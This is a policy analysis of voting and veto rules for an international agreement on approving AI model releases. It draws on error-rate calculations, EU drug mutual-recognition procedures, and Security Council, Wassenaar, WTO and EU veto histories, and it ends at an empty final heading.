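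Members that talk to each other can also avoid much of the trouble with vetoes. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) added two features of real trials to the jury model: limited communication between jurors, and a mistrial when they cannot agree. Under some conditions, either feature makes it best for jurors to vote honestly, and unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule. Regulators could share their test results before voting and run more tests if they disagreed. This would not help with secret intelligence, which members would still have to guess at from each other's votes. A regulator might also hesitate to approve a model that had failed the regulator's own test, since it would have to explain the decision if something went wrong.

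All these calculations assume that members want the same outcome, and governments with conflicting interests may misuse any of the rules.

### A mistake that lasts and one that may not

β is defined as if both mistakes were final, but members can reconsider a refusal. Suppose they correct every false refusal after a year, and the delay loses a fraction v of the model's benefit. The loss from a false refusal is then vG instead of G, so the members should use β/v in place of β when choosing the rule.

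If 90% of proposals are good and a bad release does 20 times as much harm as a good one does good, β is 2.2 and a simple majority is best. If members can correct refusals but the delay loses 30% of the benefit, β rises to 2.2/0.3 ≈ 7.4, which calls for four approvals out of five. For a closed model that the developer could withdraw after a tenth of the harm, β would be only 0.74, and a simple majority would be enough. Unanimity would be justified for the open model only if the delay lost less than about 3.5% of the benefit. Even this calculation overstates the case for strict rules, since it assumes that the second examination approves every good model and no bad ones.

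Some losses from refusing a release are also permanent, for instance if attackers find a software flaw before defenders who were denied the model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this by assuming that attackers and defenders look for substitutes while a model remains closed. If a group finds a substitute at an average rate of λ per year, the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt), so a release adds, on average, that fraction of the model's usefulness to what the group would otherwise have by then.

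Commey's illustrative rates for finding a substitute are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. At these rates, a release still gives attackers 39% of its full benefit after one year and defenders 50%, so a refusal holds back defenders more. If the rates are 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, the release gives attackers 82% and defenders 22%. Amateur attackers, who would hardly ever find a substitute, gain nearly the full benefit in either case. How soon someone else publishes a comparable model therefore affects how much harm a wrong release or a wrong refusal does.

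Commey also subtracts a one-off loss from open releases because nobody can recall them, and compares four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards were best in 44% of them, early access for defenders followed by open release in 31%, permanently controlled access in 18%, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 7%. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges chosen for the assumptions. Controlled access was best in 8% of cases with narrower ranges and 32% with wider ones. The results do show that an irreversible release can still be the better choice.

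Members could also refuse a release but give hospitals, software maintainers and other defenders early access to the model on the developer's servers. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of how to release advanced models, found that giving defenders a head start was the best choice in 80% to 95% of simulations, depending on the model. Early access would make false refusals less harmful, which would strengthen the case for strict rules.

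The head start is useful only if defenders finish their work before attackers find a substitute. In Commey's baseline, defenders do this within a year about 70% of the time. If defenders need two years on average and attackers only three months, the figure falls to 11%, however long the members extend the head start.

Competition can also stop members from waiting when they should. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build very advanced AI in which a catastrophe would hurt every competitor, whoever caused it. The size of the catastrophe therefore does not affect any competitor's decision whether to wait, whereas the standard result is that waiting becomes more valuable as the harm from an irreversible mistake grows. Single-approval recognition could have a similar effect. A regulator that expects another member to approve a dangerous model cannot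 prevent the harm by refusing, but it may lose the developer's business. If it had a veto, its refusal would stop the release, and in a joint body its vote might do so.

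## Whether the most lenient member sets the standard: the record of European drug approval

Under single-approval recognition, developers could take each model to the member most likely to approve it, and the other members would have to accept that member's standard. Drug companies in Europe have had a similar choice for decades. Some medicines, such as new cancer drugs, must go to the EU's joint committee. For most others, a company that wants to sell in several countries picks one national regulator to assess the drug and asks the rest to accept the result. If lenient regulators tend to set the standard for everyone, this record should show signs of it.

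### When objections led only to advice

In 1975, the European Community, the EU's predecessor, first tried to make national drug approvals count in other member states. A directive that year let a company with an approval in one member state ask at least five others to extend it to their markets. Those states could raise reasoned objections, and a committee of national experts then gave a non-binding opinion. In the 1980s the Community lowered the minimum from five further states to two, and the scheme became known as the multi-state procedure.

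Governments continued to object to almost every application. After the committee gave its opinion, each government still decided for itself, so the same drug could be approved in some countries and refused in others, and its permitted uses could differ between the countries that approved it. The states shared legal criteria, but each regulator in effect repeated the assessment and kept a veto over its own market. The most lenient state therefore set no standard for the others, and its approval did little to help a company sell elsewhere.

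In 1995 the EU replaced this scheme with the mutual recognition procedure, in which disputes end with a binding decision. According to *An analysis of marketing authorisation applications* (Ebbers, Langedijk and colleagues, 2015), companies have had to use this procedure since 1998 to sell a medicine in more EU countries once one has approved it. Legislation in 2004 added the decentralised procedure, which companies use to apply in several countries at once for a medicine that has no approval yet.

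### Ninety days to object

In both procedures the company chooses a reference state, whose regulator assesses the medicine. It also chooses the "concerned" states, the others where it wants to sell. Under mutual recognition, the reference state has already approved the medicine and sends the concerned states its assessment report, the approved product description and the patient leaflet. In the decentralised procedure, the reference state has 120 days to draft these documents. The concerned states then have 90 days to accept them. If they all do, each should grant its own national approval within another 30 days, provided the company promptly supplies good translations.

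A concerned state can refuse only because of a "potential serious risk to public health". *Mutual recognition and decentralised procedure*, a chapter of the EU's medicines directive, requires it to explain its reasons in detail to the company and the other states involved. The dispute then goes to a coordination group of national regulators, which has 60 days to agree and must let the company put its case. If the group fails to agree, the committee for human medicines at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) gives an opinion, and the Commission issues a decision that binds every state.

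Unlike pure single-approval recognition, this procedure lets any concerned state challenge an approval. One approval is enough if no state objects in time, but an objection moves the decision to a joint body. An objecting state can delay an approval but cannot block it alone, because the committee can outvote that state's expert. Only the states together, or the Commission, can overturn the approval.

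EMA's *Questions & answers on Article 29(4) referral procedures* (2016) explains that concerned states can raise a serious risk only if the reference state's assessment is positive. If the reference state refuses, they cannot overrule it, and the company has to improve its application or try again elsewhere. A careless regulator therefore faces objections from other states, whereas the consequence of overcaution is losing applicants.

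The European Commission's *Guideline on the definition of a potential serious risk to public health* (2006) defines such a risk as a significant probability that a serious hazard from the medicine will affect public health. Serious hazards include death, disability, hospital stays and birth defects. But states may also object that the evidence for a medicine's benefits is weak, that quality control is inadequate or that the product information is misleading. They may even object that the risks outweigh the benefits overall, which reopens almost the whole question the reference state has already answered.

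The guideline is stricter about how a state must argue. The state must show why the approval is dangerous, not just that it could be better. It cannot base an objection on its own national policies or scientific requirements, and a departure from the EU's scientific guidelines is not automatically a serious risk. It may, however, raise risks known from its own territory that are missing from the company's file. A similar clause in an agreement on AI would let a member use what it had learned from attacks on its own hospitals or banks, if it was willing to share the evidence.

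When a dispute reaches the committee, the chair appoints one member to represent the reference state and another to represent the objecting states. These two lead the assessment before the whole committee adopts an opinion. In a similar procedure for disputes over changes to approved medicines, the committee has 60 days, according to EMA's *Questions and answers*. The clock stops, usually for up to a month, while the company answers questions.

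*Reflections on Decisions Made on the Well-Established Use of Medicinal Products* (Borg, Laslop and colleagues, 2014) describes three cases that went this far. All involved old substances for which the companies relied mainly on published studies instead of running their own trials. The states disagreed about whether those studies applied to the product the company wanted to sell.

- The company iQur wanted to sell the antiviral drug ribavirin but could not show ten years of ordinary medical use in Europe for the condition it had in mind. Many of its studies had also used other formulations. The Commission refused approval about ten months after the case reached the committee.
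- Vitabalans applied for tablets of the allergy drug loratadine. In its own study, the amount of the drug in the blood did not stay within the accepted range of 80% to 125% of the original brand's. The refusal came after a year.
- Alapis applied for a liquid form of the steroid dexamethasone, although most of its more than 180 publications concerned tablets. Additional data showed that the body absorbs both forms similarly, and the Commission allowed approval after five months.

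Regulators of AI models would face similar questions, such as whether tests of one version of a model apply to a larger or slightly modified one. Later applicants also learned from the rulings in the three cases what evidence they would need, which matters because the EU had no official guideline for this type of application.

The Commission can depart from the committee's advice. In December 2010, under the centralised procedure, the committee recommended approving Orphacol, a treatment for rare inherited disorders of bile acid production. The Commission refused on legal grounds, and a European court did not order it to reverse the refusal until July 2013. If an AI agreement also left the final decision to a political institution, a developer might convince the technical reviewers and still wait years for permission.

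### Eight years of applications

Ebbers and colleagues studied all 10,392 applications that went through the two procedures from 2006 to 2013, of which 2,822 used mutual recognition and 7,570 used the decentralised procedure. They took details of disputes from public records, and two researchers independently sorted the objections by type. An application counted as a failure if the authorities refused it or the company withdrew it.

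Of these applications, 377 (3.6%) led to a dispute in the coordination group. The group settled 272 by consensus, of which 239 were approved and 33 failed. The other 105 went to arbitration, where 68 were approved and 37 failed. In all, 70 disputed applications failed, which is 19% of the disputes and 0.7% of all applications. An objection was therefore much weaker than a veto, but a favourable assessment by the reference state did not guarantee approval either.

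| Main objection | Disputes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the clinical studies | 64 | 21 (33%) |
| Equivalence to an existing medicine | 64 | 21 (33%) |
| Balance of benefits and risks | 83 | 8 (10%) |
| Quality | 38 | 3 (8%) |
| Product information or procedure | 40 | 2 (5%) |
| Several kinds at once | 88 | 15 (17%) |

Objectors did best when they pointed to a missing or failed study. They did much worse when they disagreed about how to weigh benefits and risks. All 19 medicines in that group that faced a specific safety objection gained approval. One likely reason is that states can settle an argument about safety by changing the dose, adding a warning or narrowing the permitted use, but changing the leaflet can't make a copy equivalent to the original. Ebbers and colleagues did not count such restrictions, so the objecting state probably got part of what it wanted in some of these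 approvals.

The share of applications that led to a dispute fell from 14.5% in 2006 to 1.6% in 2013. Companies were switching to the decentralised procedure, under which only 1.8% of applications led to disputes, compared with 8.6% under mutual recognition. Under mutual recognition, one state has already approved the medicine and may be reluctant to change the terms. A company using the decentralised procedure has no approval to lose, so it can more easily withdraw and try again. But at these average rates, even a complete switch would have reduced the share only from 8.6% to 1.8%, so the fall must have had other causes too.

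Ebbers and colleagues think that companies and regulators learned from experience. Companies submitted better applications, and regulators had the 2006 guideline and a growing number of past decisions to help them agree early. Companies may also have withdrawn weak applications sooner, or avoided countries that were likely to object. If they mainly avoided strict countries, the fall in disputes is not very reassuring, because the most critical regulators no longer saw the applications.

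The outcomes of the disputes do not show which explanation is right. In the first four years, 53 of 307 disputes (17%) ended in failure, compared with 17 of 70 (24%) in the last four. The higher rate would fit regulators giving up their weaker objections, but the later numbers are small, and the yearly figures show no clear trend.

Disputes arose in 10.5% of applications with a full dossier, which is the company's own complete set of studies, and in 3.1% of applications for generics, which are copies of existing medicines. But only 4 of the 63 disputed applications with a full dossier failed, compared with 50 of the 248 for generics. The share of all applications that failed after a dispute was therefore almost the same for both, at 0.7% and 0.6%. States disagreed more often about new evidence, but they usually found terms on which they could accept the medicine.

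The public records leave out applications that fail before they reach the coordination group, so Ebbers and colleagues sent a survey to 58 companies, of which 16 replied with information on 208 applications. About 11% of these had failed at this earlier stage. A separate study of decentralised applications filed in the Netherlands found a failure rate of 9.8%, which suggests that the survey's figure is roughly right. However, generics made up 78% of all applications in the main study, and few makers of generics took part in the survey. The European generics association declined the invitation.

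Early refusals and withdrawals seem to stop far more medicines than formal disputes do. Some of these withdrawals may follow informal objections from concerned states, so the low dispute rate probably understates those states' influence. Nobody seems to have repeated the study for the years since 2013. The results may be different now, partly because the United Kingdom, then a frequent reference state, has left the EU.

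### Do companies choose lenient regulators?

Companies favour a few regulators. The Netherlands, Germany, Denmark, the United Kingdom and Sweden were the reference states in 78% of the disputes and for 69% of the approvals listed in the index of these procedures. A company may prefer a regulator that is fast or knows its type of product well, so this pattern alone is not evidence of leniency. But national regulators earn fees from assessments, so they have a reason to please applicants.

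The outcomes of the disputes differed greatly between reference states.

| Reference state | Disputes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 54 | 29 (54%) |
| Germany | 68 | 9 (13%) |
| United Kingdom | 51 | 6 (12%) |
| Netherlands | 81 | 4 (5%) |
| Sweden | 37 | 0 |
| All others | 86 | 22 (26%) |

Denmark was the reference state in 14% of the disputes but 41% of the failures. A lenient regulator would produce this pattern by approving weak applications that other states then challenged successfully. The refused ribavirin was one such case, since its procedure number shows it came through Denmark.

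Other explanations are possible. Different types of medicine went to different reference states, and Denmark may have received more of the difficult ones. Ebbers and colleagues did not know the reference state for applications that caused no dispute, so they could not calculate how often other states challenged each regulator's assessments or adjust for differences between the products. A regulator whose assessments rarely caused disputes could still have a high failure rate among the few that did.

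If companies went to Denmark because it was lenient, this did not help them much once another state objected, because more than half of those applications failed. A lenient standard could still have prevailed when no state objected, and the study has no information on whether those medicines later caused problems.

Companies also choose the concerned states, and there is slightly stronger evidence that they make this choice strategically. The disputed applications that failed had a median of 5.5 concerned states, whereas those that succeeded had 8, even though each additional state is another potential objector. Ebbers and colleagues suggest that companies that expected trouble applied only in selected countries. They add that companies may run several procedures for one product, particularly for medicines sold without a prescription, because countries disagree about which conditions people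 should treat themselves.

In the survey, companies withdrew 10% of their applications from some countries but not all. They gave reasons other than safety for most withdrawals. They may have been avoiding arguments over evidence or wording, or they may have decided that the market was no longer worth the trouble.

A company cannot end a dispute by withdrawing only from the country that objected, because patients elsewhere would still receive a medicine that one regulator considered a serious risk. According to EMA, once a concerned state has raised such a risk, a withdrawal in some countries does not stop the coordination group from discussing it or the committee from taking up the case. To end the dispute, the company has to withdraw throughout the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Under mutual recognition, this means also giving up the approval it already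 has in the reference state.

The rule does not help if the company never applied in the strict country or withdrew before that country formally objected. But if the company later wants to add countries, they can object too, citing any serious risk that an earlier arbitration has not already covered. A company can therefore put off facing a strict regulator, but it cannot use an easy approval elsewhere to take away that regulator's chance to object.

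### What the new EU law changes

The European Parliament gave final approval to a reform of EU medicines law on 25 November 2026. The reform enters into force on 23 December, and most of its provisions apply from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from EPTRI, a European network for research on children's medicines. The Commission's original proposal kept both procedures, the coordination group and the binding decision at the end, as the list of articles in EU Monitor's *Artikelen bij COM(2023)192* (2023) shows.

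One change could make it harder for companies to avoid strict regulators. According to Mondaq's *EU regulatory reform for medicinal products*, a summary written before the law's adoption, a state the company did not choose may ask to join a procedure for "justified public health reasons". The aim may be mainly to help countries where companies tend not to offer their medicines, but a regulator with doubts about a product could perhaps use the same provision to take part in the assessment.

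The reform would also let regulators stop examining a decentralised application within 90 days if the data were not good or mature enough. If the company did not fix the problems by the reference state's deadline, the application would count as withdrawn. Companies would then have less reason to submit an unfinished application and improve it in response to the regulators' questions. AI regulators might want the same power, since developers could otherwise rely on them for free testing.

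The compromise text that the Council of the European Union (2026) circulated lets a company make certain minor changes to a medicine's label or leaflet if the regulator has not opposed them within 90 days and they do not affect the approved product description. Members of an AI agreement could similarly let developers publish small corrections to an approved model unless someone objected, although they would have to agree on which corrections count as small.

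### From medicines to model weights

In theory, adding reasoned objections and arbitration would remove most of the danger from a lenient member. Suppose again that five members each judge a release correctly 80% of the time, independently of one another. The developer picks one as the reference member, the other four also test the model, and any objection leads to a binding majority vote among all five. A bad release then passes only if the reference member and at least two others mistake it for a good one, which happens 3.6% of the time. A good release passes 77.8% of the time.

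If the developer may try all five members as the reference member, these figures rise to 5.8% and 94.2%, the same as under a simple majority. A model with at least three favourable tests will always find a willing reference member and win the vote, and any other model will lose. Shopping around therefore gives a developer no advantage over applying to a joint body. By contrast, single-approval recognition would let 67.2% of bad releases through.

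This result depends on the other members testing the model, and they have little reason to do so if they expect somebody else to find any problem. Suppose each of the four other members tests a quarter of the applications and objects to 80% of the bad models it tests, so that it objects to 20% of all bad models. If the reference member approves a bad model, the chance that none of the others objects is 0.8⁴ ≈ 41%. An agreement could prevent this by assigning at least one other member to test each model, preferably one that the developer did not choose.

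Such a system would probably be harder to run for AI than the European record suggests. Most of the medicines were generics, so doctors already had years of experience with the substance, and regulators could concentrate on quality and on whether the copy worked like the original. An advanced AI model is more like a medicine with a full dossier, the kind that led to disputes more than three times as often. Europe's regulators had also shared legal criteria for decades before 2006, when 14.5% of applications still led to disputes. The share could well be higher in the first years of an AI agreement.

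A developer could ask for a quicker review of a model that was no more capable than one already available, much as a company does for a generic drug. But regulators could reject the loratadine tablets because they had agreed in advance how far a copy may differ from the original. There is no comparable limit on how far two models may differ in their ability to help with a cyberattack or a pathogen.

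Medicines regulators can also correct a mistaken approval. The Commission revoked its conditional approval of the liver drug Ocaliva in 2024. EMA's *Annexes to the annual report of the European Medicines Agency 2025* (2026) records that the EU's courts refused the company's request to suspend that decision. Ocaliva was approved through the centralised procedure, but states can revoke national approvals too. Published model weights can't be recalled, so any objection has to come before the release.

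Drafters would therefore have to leave out the European rule allowing states that accepted the assessment to approve the medicine while the committee is considering a dispute, if the company asks and subject to the final decision. If even one member did this for an open-weight model, the weights would be public and the arbitration would be pointless, so every objection would have to suspend the release everywhere. The objection period and the reviews by the coordination group and the committee can together take 210 days, as long as a centralised assessment, not counting the reference state's own assessment or any pauses. Members might therefore need a panel ready to start work as soon as somebody objected.

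They would also have fewer ways to compromise than medicines regulators. They could ask the developer to retrain the model without some of its dangerous knowledge and submit it again, but that costs more than rewriting a medicine's leaflet. More disputes would probably end in outright approval or refusal, so the high share of disputed medicines that gained approval is a poor guide to how often disputed AI models would.

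The rules for AI could be simpler in one respect. A drug company can leave a strict country out of its application because it will not then sell the medicine there. Published weights reach every country, so the agreement should treat every member as a concerned state for every release. A developer could then not avoid an objection by leaving out strict countries, unless it published from a state outside the agreement.

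## Whether vetoes are used as leverage: the Security Council and other bodies

In Europe's drug approval procedures, the other states can outvote a regulator that objects, so an objection gives it little bargaining power. A full veto gives much more, because nobody can overrule it. A member with a veto over model releases could use it to stop a dangerous model, but it could also demand something in return for letting a harmless one through.

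### What a veto is worth

A refusal is sincere if the member believes the release would do more harm than good, or would do too much harm to its own people. A holdout has no such objection but withholds consent to get better terms, such as free use of the developer's servers, or to avoid a burden. Hostage-taking means blocking the release to win something unrelated. For example, China might block the release of an American model until the United States relaxed its export controls on chips.

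The other members can sometimes tell these motives apart by asking what would change the objector's mind. Better safeguards or reassuring tests should satisfy a sincere objector, whereas a member using its veto as leverage would accept the same model unchanged once it got its concession. But motives can be mixed. If a member expects to suffer 5 units of harm and demands 8 units in return for its consent, 5 are fair compensation and 3 are profit from the veto.

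Suppose a release would be worth 60 units to the developer's home state and would neither help nor harm another member, which has a veto. If the home state paid that member anything between 0 and 60 units for its consent, both would be better off than with no release. If they split the gain evenly, the home state would pay 30 units.

The blocking member and the home state may also fail to agree. Suppose the blocking member knows only that the release is worth between 0 and 60 to the home state, with every value equally likely. If it makes a single, final demand for a payment p, the home state accepts with probability (60 − p)/60. The blocking member's expected income, p(60 − p)/60, is highest when p = 30. Half the time, the release is worth less than 30 to the home state, so it refuses to pay and a harmless model stays unpublished.

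More veto holders make this worse. If m members each set a demand without coordinating, each does best by asking for 60/(m + 1), and the home state accepts their combined demands with probability 1/(m + 1).

| Members demanding payment | Demand of each | Total demanded | Chance of release | Expected income of all blockers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 50% | 15 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 33% | 13.3 |
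| 4 | 12 | 48 | 20% | 9.6 |
| 8 | 6.7 | 53.3 | 11% | 5.9 |

As the number of blockers grows, each asks for less, but the total they demand rises because none of them considers that its own demand may prevent the others from being paid. Eight blockers together end up with less than one would have got alone. The French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot described the same problem in 1838, using the example of one monopolist selling copper and another selling zinc to brass makers.

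In a nine-member joint body that decides by simple majority, the home state needs only four of the other eight votes. If one member demands a payment, the home state can seek another member's vote instead, and this competition should keep any payment low.

A threat to block a release is also less convincing when the member making it would lose by carrying it out. Open-weight models are useful almost everywhere, so many members would hurt their own businesses and universities by blocking a harmless one. The threat is most convincing from a member that has little use for the model or whose companies sell a competing one.

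### The Security Council's vetoes

The UN Security Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Under Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, a non-procedural decision needs nine votes, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". Any of the five can therefore veto such a decision by voting against it, though by long practice an abstention does not count as a veto.

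*Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) counts 320 vetoes up to 7 April 2026. Euronews' *Russia, China block US push to maintain UN oversight of Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that China and Russia have since blocked an American-backed draft on monitoring sanctions against Iran. On 30 October Russia also vetoed an American draft on Western Sahara. The totals below include these later vetoes but leave out two on the choice of a Secretary-General, because the official records do not identify who cast them.

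| Permanent member | Vetoes | Of these, against new UN members |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 158 | 51 |
| United States | 94 | 7 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 |
| China | 23 | 2 |
| France | 18 | 0 |
| Total | 323 | 60 |

Most of these vetoes seem to have been meant to stop the decision itself, for the government's own sake or an ally's, rather than to gain concessions in return for consent. According to *Living with the Veto* (2026), by the independent research organisation Security Council Report, the United States has most often used its veto to protect Israel, and Russia has vetoed 18 drafts on Syria since 2011. Between 1974 and 1981 Britain, France and the United States jointly vetoed ten drafts on South Africa and its occupation of Namibia. All three had strong economic ties with South Africa and argued that punishing it would be counterproductive. A member that vetoed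 a foreign model to protect its own AI companies would similarly be trying to stop the release itself.

The count does not include threats, however. If a permanent member signals that it will vote against a draft, the sponsors may weaken it or never put it to a vote. Diplomats call this a "pocket veto". Security Council Report considers such threats very hard to document, because a written record exists only if somebody circulates the draft. A successful holdout may also leave no record, since the member gets its terms and then votes in favour.

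### Applicants held for ransom

The clearest evidence that states use vetoes as leverage comes from applications to join the UN. The Security Council has to recommend each new member to the General Assembly. In August 1946 the United States proposed admitting all eight states that had applied, but the Soviet Union insisted on considering each one separately. It then vetoed Ireland, Portugal and Transjordan (now Jordan). Two Soviet-backed applicants, Albania and Mongolia, failed because they did not get the seven votes they needed from the Council, which then had eleven members. Western states and their allies had enough votes to keep out Soviet allies without a veto.

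The two sides soon switched positions on package deals. In 1947 the Soviet Union offered to accept Italy and Finland if the Council also admitted Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether a member that considered an applicant qualified could make its consent depend on the admission of others. In *Conditions of Admission of a State to Membership in the United Nations* (1948), the Court held by nine votes to six that it could not. The Charter lists five conditions: an applicant must be a state, be peace-loving, accept the Charter's obligations, and be able and willing to carry them out. The Court held that this list was complete and that each application deserved a vote on its own merits.

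The opinion was advisory and covered only the reasons a member states before voting. The Court considered the reasons behind the vote itself a matter of individual judgement, "subject to no control". It also allowed members to weigh any political factor that they could reasonably, and in good faith, connect with the five conditions. A government that wanted to keep an applicant out could therefore say it doubted the applicant's independence, as the Soviet Union did with Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, in 1948.

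The Soviet Union kept offering package deals openly. In one week in September 1952, it vetoed the applications of Libya, Japan, Vietnam, Cambodia and Laos, although the other ten members of the Council supported all five. TIME's *United Nations Five More Nyets* reports that during the debate the Soviet delegate repeated an old offer to stop vetoing Western-backed applicants such as Austria, Ireland and Italy if the Council let in Albania, Bulgaria, Hungary, Romania and Mongolia. The Council refused. The UN admitted no new members between September 1950 and December 1955.

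Most governments eventually preferred a compromise to the principle. On 8 December 1955 the General Assembly voted 52 to 2, with 5 abstentions, to ask the Council to consider 18 applicants together. *Political and Security Questions*, a chapter of the United Nations yearbook, summarises the debate. Canada, which introduced the proposal for 28 states, argued that only a compromise could end the deadlock. Australia voted in favour but complained that the plan sacrificed the Charter's conditions to political necessity. Cuba and China, which was then represented by the government in Taiwan, voted against the plan because they considered it contrary to the Court's opinion.

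The plan nearly collapsed in the Council on 13 December. China proposed adding South Korea and South Vietnam to the list, and the Soviet Union vetoed both. China vetoed Mongolia, and the Soviet Union vetoed all 13 non-communist applicants among the 18. Only Albania, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania were left, and when the Council voted on them as a group, only the Soviet Union supported them. The next day the Soviet delegate withdrew his earlier votes and proposed 16 of the 18, leaving out Mongolia and Japan. The UN admitted all 16 the same day, including Ireland, Portugal and Jordan, which had waited nine years.

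The Soviet Union kept using Japan's admission as leverage. It vetoed Japan again on 15 December 1955, although its delegate had just told the Council that it still supported admitting Japan. When Britain proposed a statement that Japan was fully qualified, the Soviet delegate asked to add Mongolia, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *708th Meeting* (1955). The British delegate called such a bargain "the height of cynicism" and pointed out that the Soviet Union was then negotiating a treaty with Japan. Japan joined in December 1956, two months after a joint declaration in which the Soviet Union promised to support its application. Mongolia joined in 1961 together with Mauritania, whose admission the Soviet Union had vetoed the year before.

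The United States later did something similar. The Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council* veto list shows that it vetoed the membership applications of North and South Vietnam in August 1975 and again in September. The United States objected that the Council had refused even to consider South Korea's application. Unified Vietnam joined in 1977, but South Korea did not join until 1991, on the same day as North Korea.

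Using vetoes as leverage largely worked for the Soviet Union, since four of its five candidates were admitted with the package and the fifth six years later. Moscow could also say that it was retaliating. Sievers and Daws (2025), in *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace*, write that it saw its vetoes as a response to an unfair Western effort to keep out socialist states. Similarly, if a Western majority in a joint body kept refusing Chinese models, a Chinese veto over American ones might be Beijing's only way to get its models considered fairly.

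But package deals would be far more dangerous for AI models than for UN membership. Admitting a doubtful state did little lasting damage, whereas nobody can take back a harmful model once its weights are published. When members trade approvals, a veto can lead to the kind of release it was meant to stop. Suppose one model would do 10 units of net good and another 6 units of net harm, and the second model's home state vetoes the first until the others approve both. Together the two models do 4 units of net good, so if every member gains something from the package, they may all consent, even though publishing only the first would do 10.

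### A debate after every veto

In April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the General Assembly decided to meet within ten working days of any veto, unless it was already discussing the matter in an emergency session. The permanent member that cast the veto does not have to explain itself, but by the end of 2025 every member that had cast one had chosen to speak at these meetings, according to Security Council Report. Liechtenstein led the initiative, and France, Britain and the United States were among its 83 sponsors. France and Britain gave up little, because neither has cast a veto since 1989.

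Little evidence suggests that the debates have made vetoes rarer. Sievers and Daws count 58 vetoed draft resolutions from 2000 to September 2025, 17 of them after the new rule. That is about five a year under the rule and fewer than two a year before it. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza probably explain much of the increase, and nobody can know how many vetoes there would have been without the debates. Still, permanent members seem willing to defend a veto in public when they feel strongly about the matter.

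Aid to Syria is a possible success. Russia vetoed an extension of cross-border deliveries on 8 July 2022, but the Council agreed on one a few days later. Denmark suggested in the Assembly that pressure from the Council's ten elected members may have helped. The Assembly did not debate the veto until 21 July, so the debate cannot have produced the agreement, though the prospect of it might have contributed.

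In the 1 October 2026 debate on the Iran vetoes, the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said that these meetings "cannot substitute for effective Security Council action", according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

The Western Sahara veto shows how much depends on what happens when no resolution passes. *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (Lederer, 2026) describes two drafts that the Council considered on 30 October. The American draft would have supported Morocco's claim to the territory and closed the UN's peacekeeping mission the following April. The Russian draft would have extended the mission for a year. Russia vetoed the first, and the second failed with only three votes. The mission's mandate ran out the next day, although neither draft proposed to end it so soon. *Beyond the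 Veto* (Gaston, 2026) reports that the mission was already winding up when the Assembly held its debate on 10 and 11 November.

When a decision expires unless everyone renews it, a member with a veto can threaten to let it lapse whenever it is due for renewal. An approval of open weights would never need renewal, so a member could demand concessions only once for each model. A debate could do more good after a refused release than it did for Western Sahara, because the developer would still have the model and the members could change their minds.

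### Export lists, trade judges and EU money

The 42 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on lists of weapons and dual-use technology whose export each of them should control. Every change needs consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block one. For many years the lists grew with little public dispute. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the members still agreed on minor changes but not on important new controls, such as those on quantum computers and equipment for making advanced chips. Russia had an obvious reason to oppose these controls because it was a likely target.

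Despite the veto, other Wassenaar members, including Britain, France, Spain, the Netherlands, Canada and Japan, adopted similar national controls. The United States did the same in September 2024, with easier licensing for exports to countries whose rules matched its own. A year later the European Commission added such items to the common EU list, although Wassenaar had not adopted them, and the change took effect in November 2025. The veto thus delayed common controls, and exporters now have to follow several national lists instead of one.

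An AI agreement would need its own list of dangerous capabilities, which members would have to keep up to date. If every change required unanimity, one member could block updates while models improved. Members with stricter views used national rules to fill such gaps in export controls, but that would not work here, because a model cleared under the outdated list would still reach their residents.

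The World Trade Organization (WTO) tried to protect its dispute system from vetoes. Before 1995, a government that lost a trade case could block the ruling. Since then, rulings have taken effect unless all members, including the winner, agree to reject them. But appointing judges to the Appellate Body, which hears appeals, still requires consensus. The United States has blocked appointments since 2017, complaining that the judges exceeded their powers and ignored deadlines. By December 2019 too few judges were left to hear an appeal, and all seven seats have been empty since 30 November 2020. A government that loses a case can now leave it unresolved by appealing, because there are no judges to hear the appeal.

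It's hard to say whether the United States is holding out to force a reform of the system or blocking sincerely because it would rather have no Appellate Body at all. Its complaints about the judges are long-standing, and some other governments share a few of them, but it has refused all appointments without objecting to particular candidates.

In 2020 the EU, China and others set up an alternative under which members agree in advance to settle WTO appeals by arbitration. More than 50 of the WTO's 166 members now take part, including Japan, Britain and each EU country. The arbitrators gave their first ruling in December 2022, on Colombian duties on frozen fries from Europe. The scheme does not help a country in a dispute with the United States, which has not joined. If members of an AI agreement set up a panel to review vetoes, they should not require unanimity to appoint its judges. A unanimity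 rule would let a single member block appointments and disable the panel before it heard its first case.

The European Union offers a clearer example of linkage. In late 2022 Hungary was blocking an €18 billion loan to Ukraine and a minimum tax on large companies, both of which needed unanimous approval. Meanwhile, the other governments were deciding whether to freeze €7.5 billion of Hungary's EU funds over corruption and whether to approve its €5.8 billion recovery plan. In a deal reached on 12 December, Hungary dropped its objections, and the others agreed to freeze €6.3 billion instead and approved the plan subject to conditions.

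Hungary said that it opposed more joint borrowing on principle. The other governments had leverage over Hungary too, because they could freeze its money without its consent. They had also prepared a way to lend to Ukraine without Hungary, which reduced the value of its veto. In December 2025 EU governments used emergency powers, which require only a qualified majority, to keep Russian central-bank assets frozen indefinitely. Until then, the freeze had to be renewed unanimously every six months, so Hungary or any other member could have threatened to end it.

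### In defence of the veto

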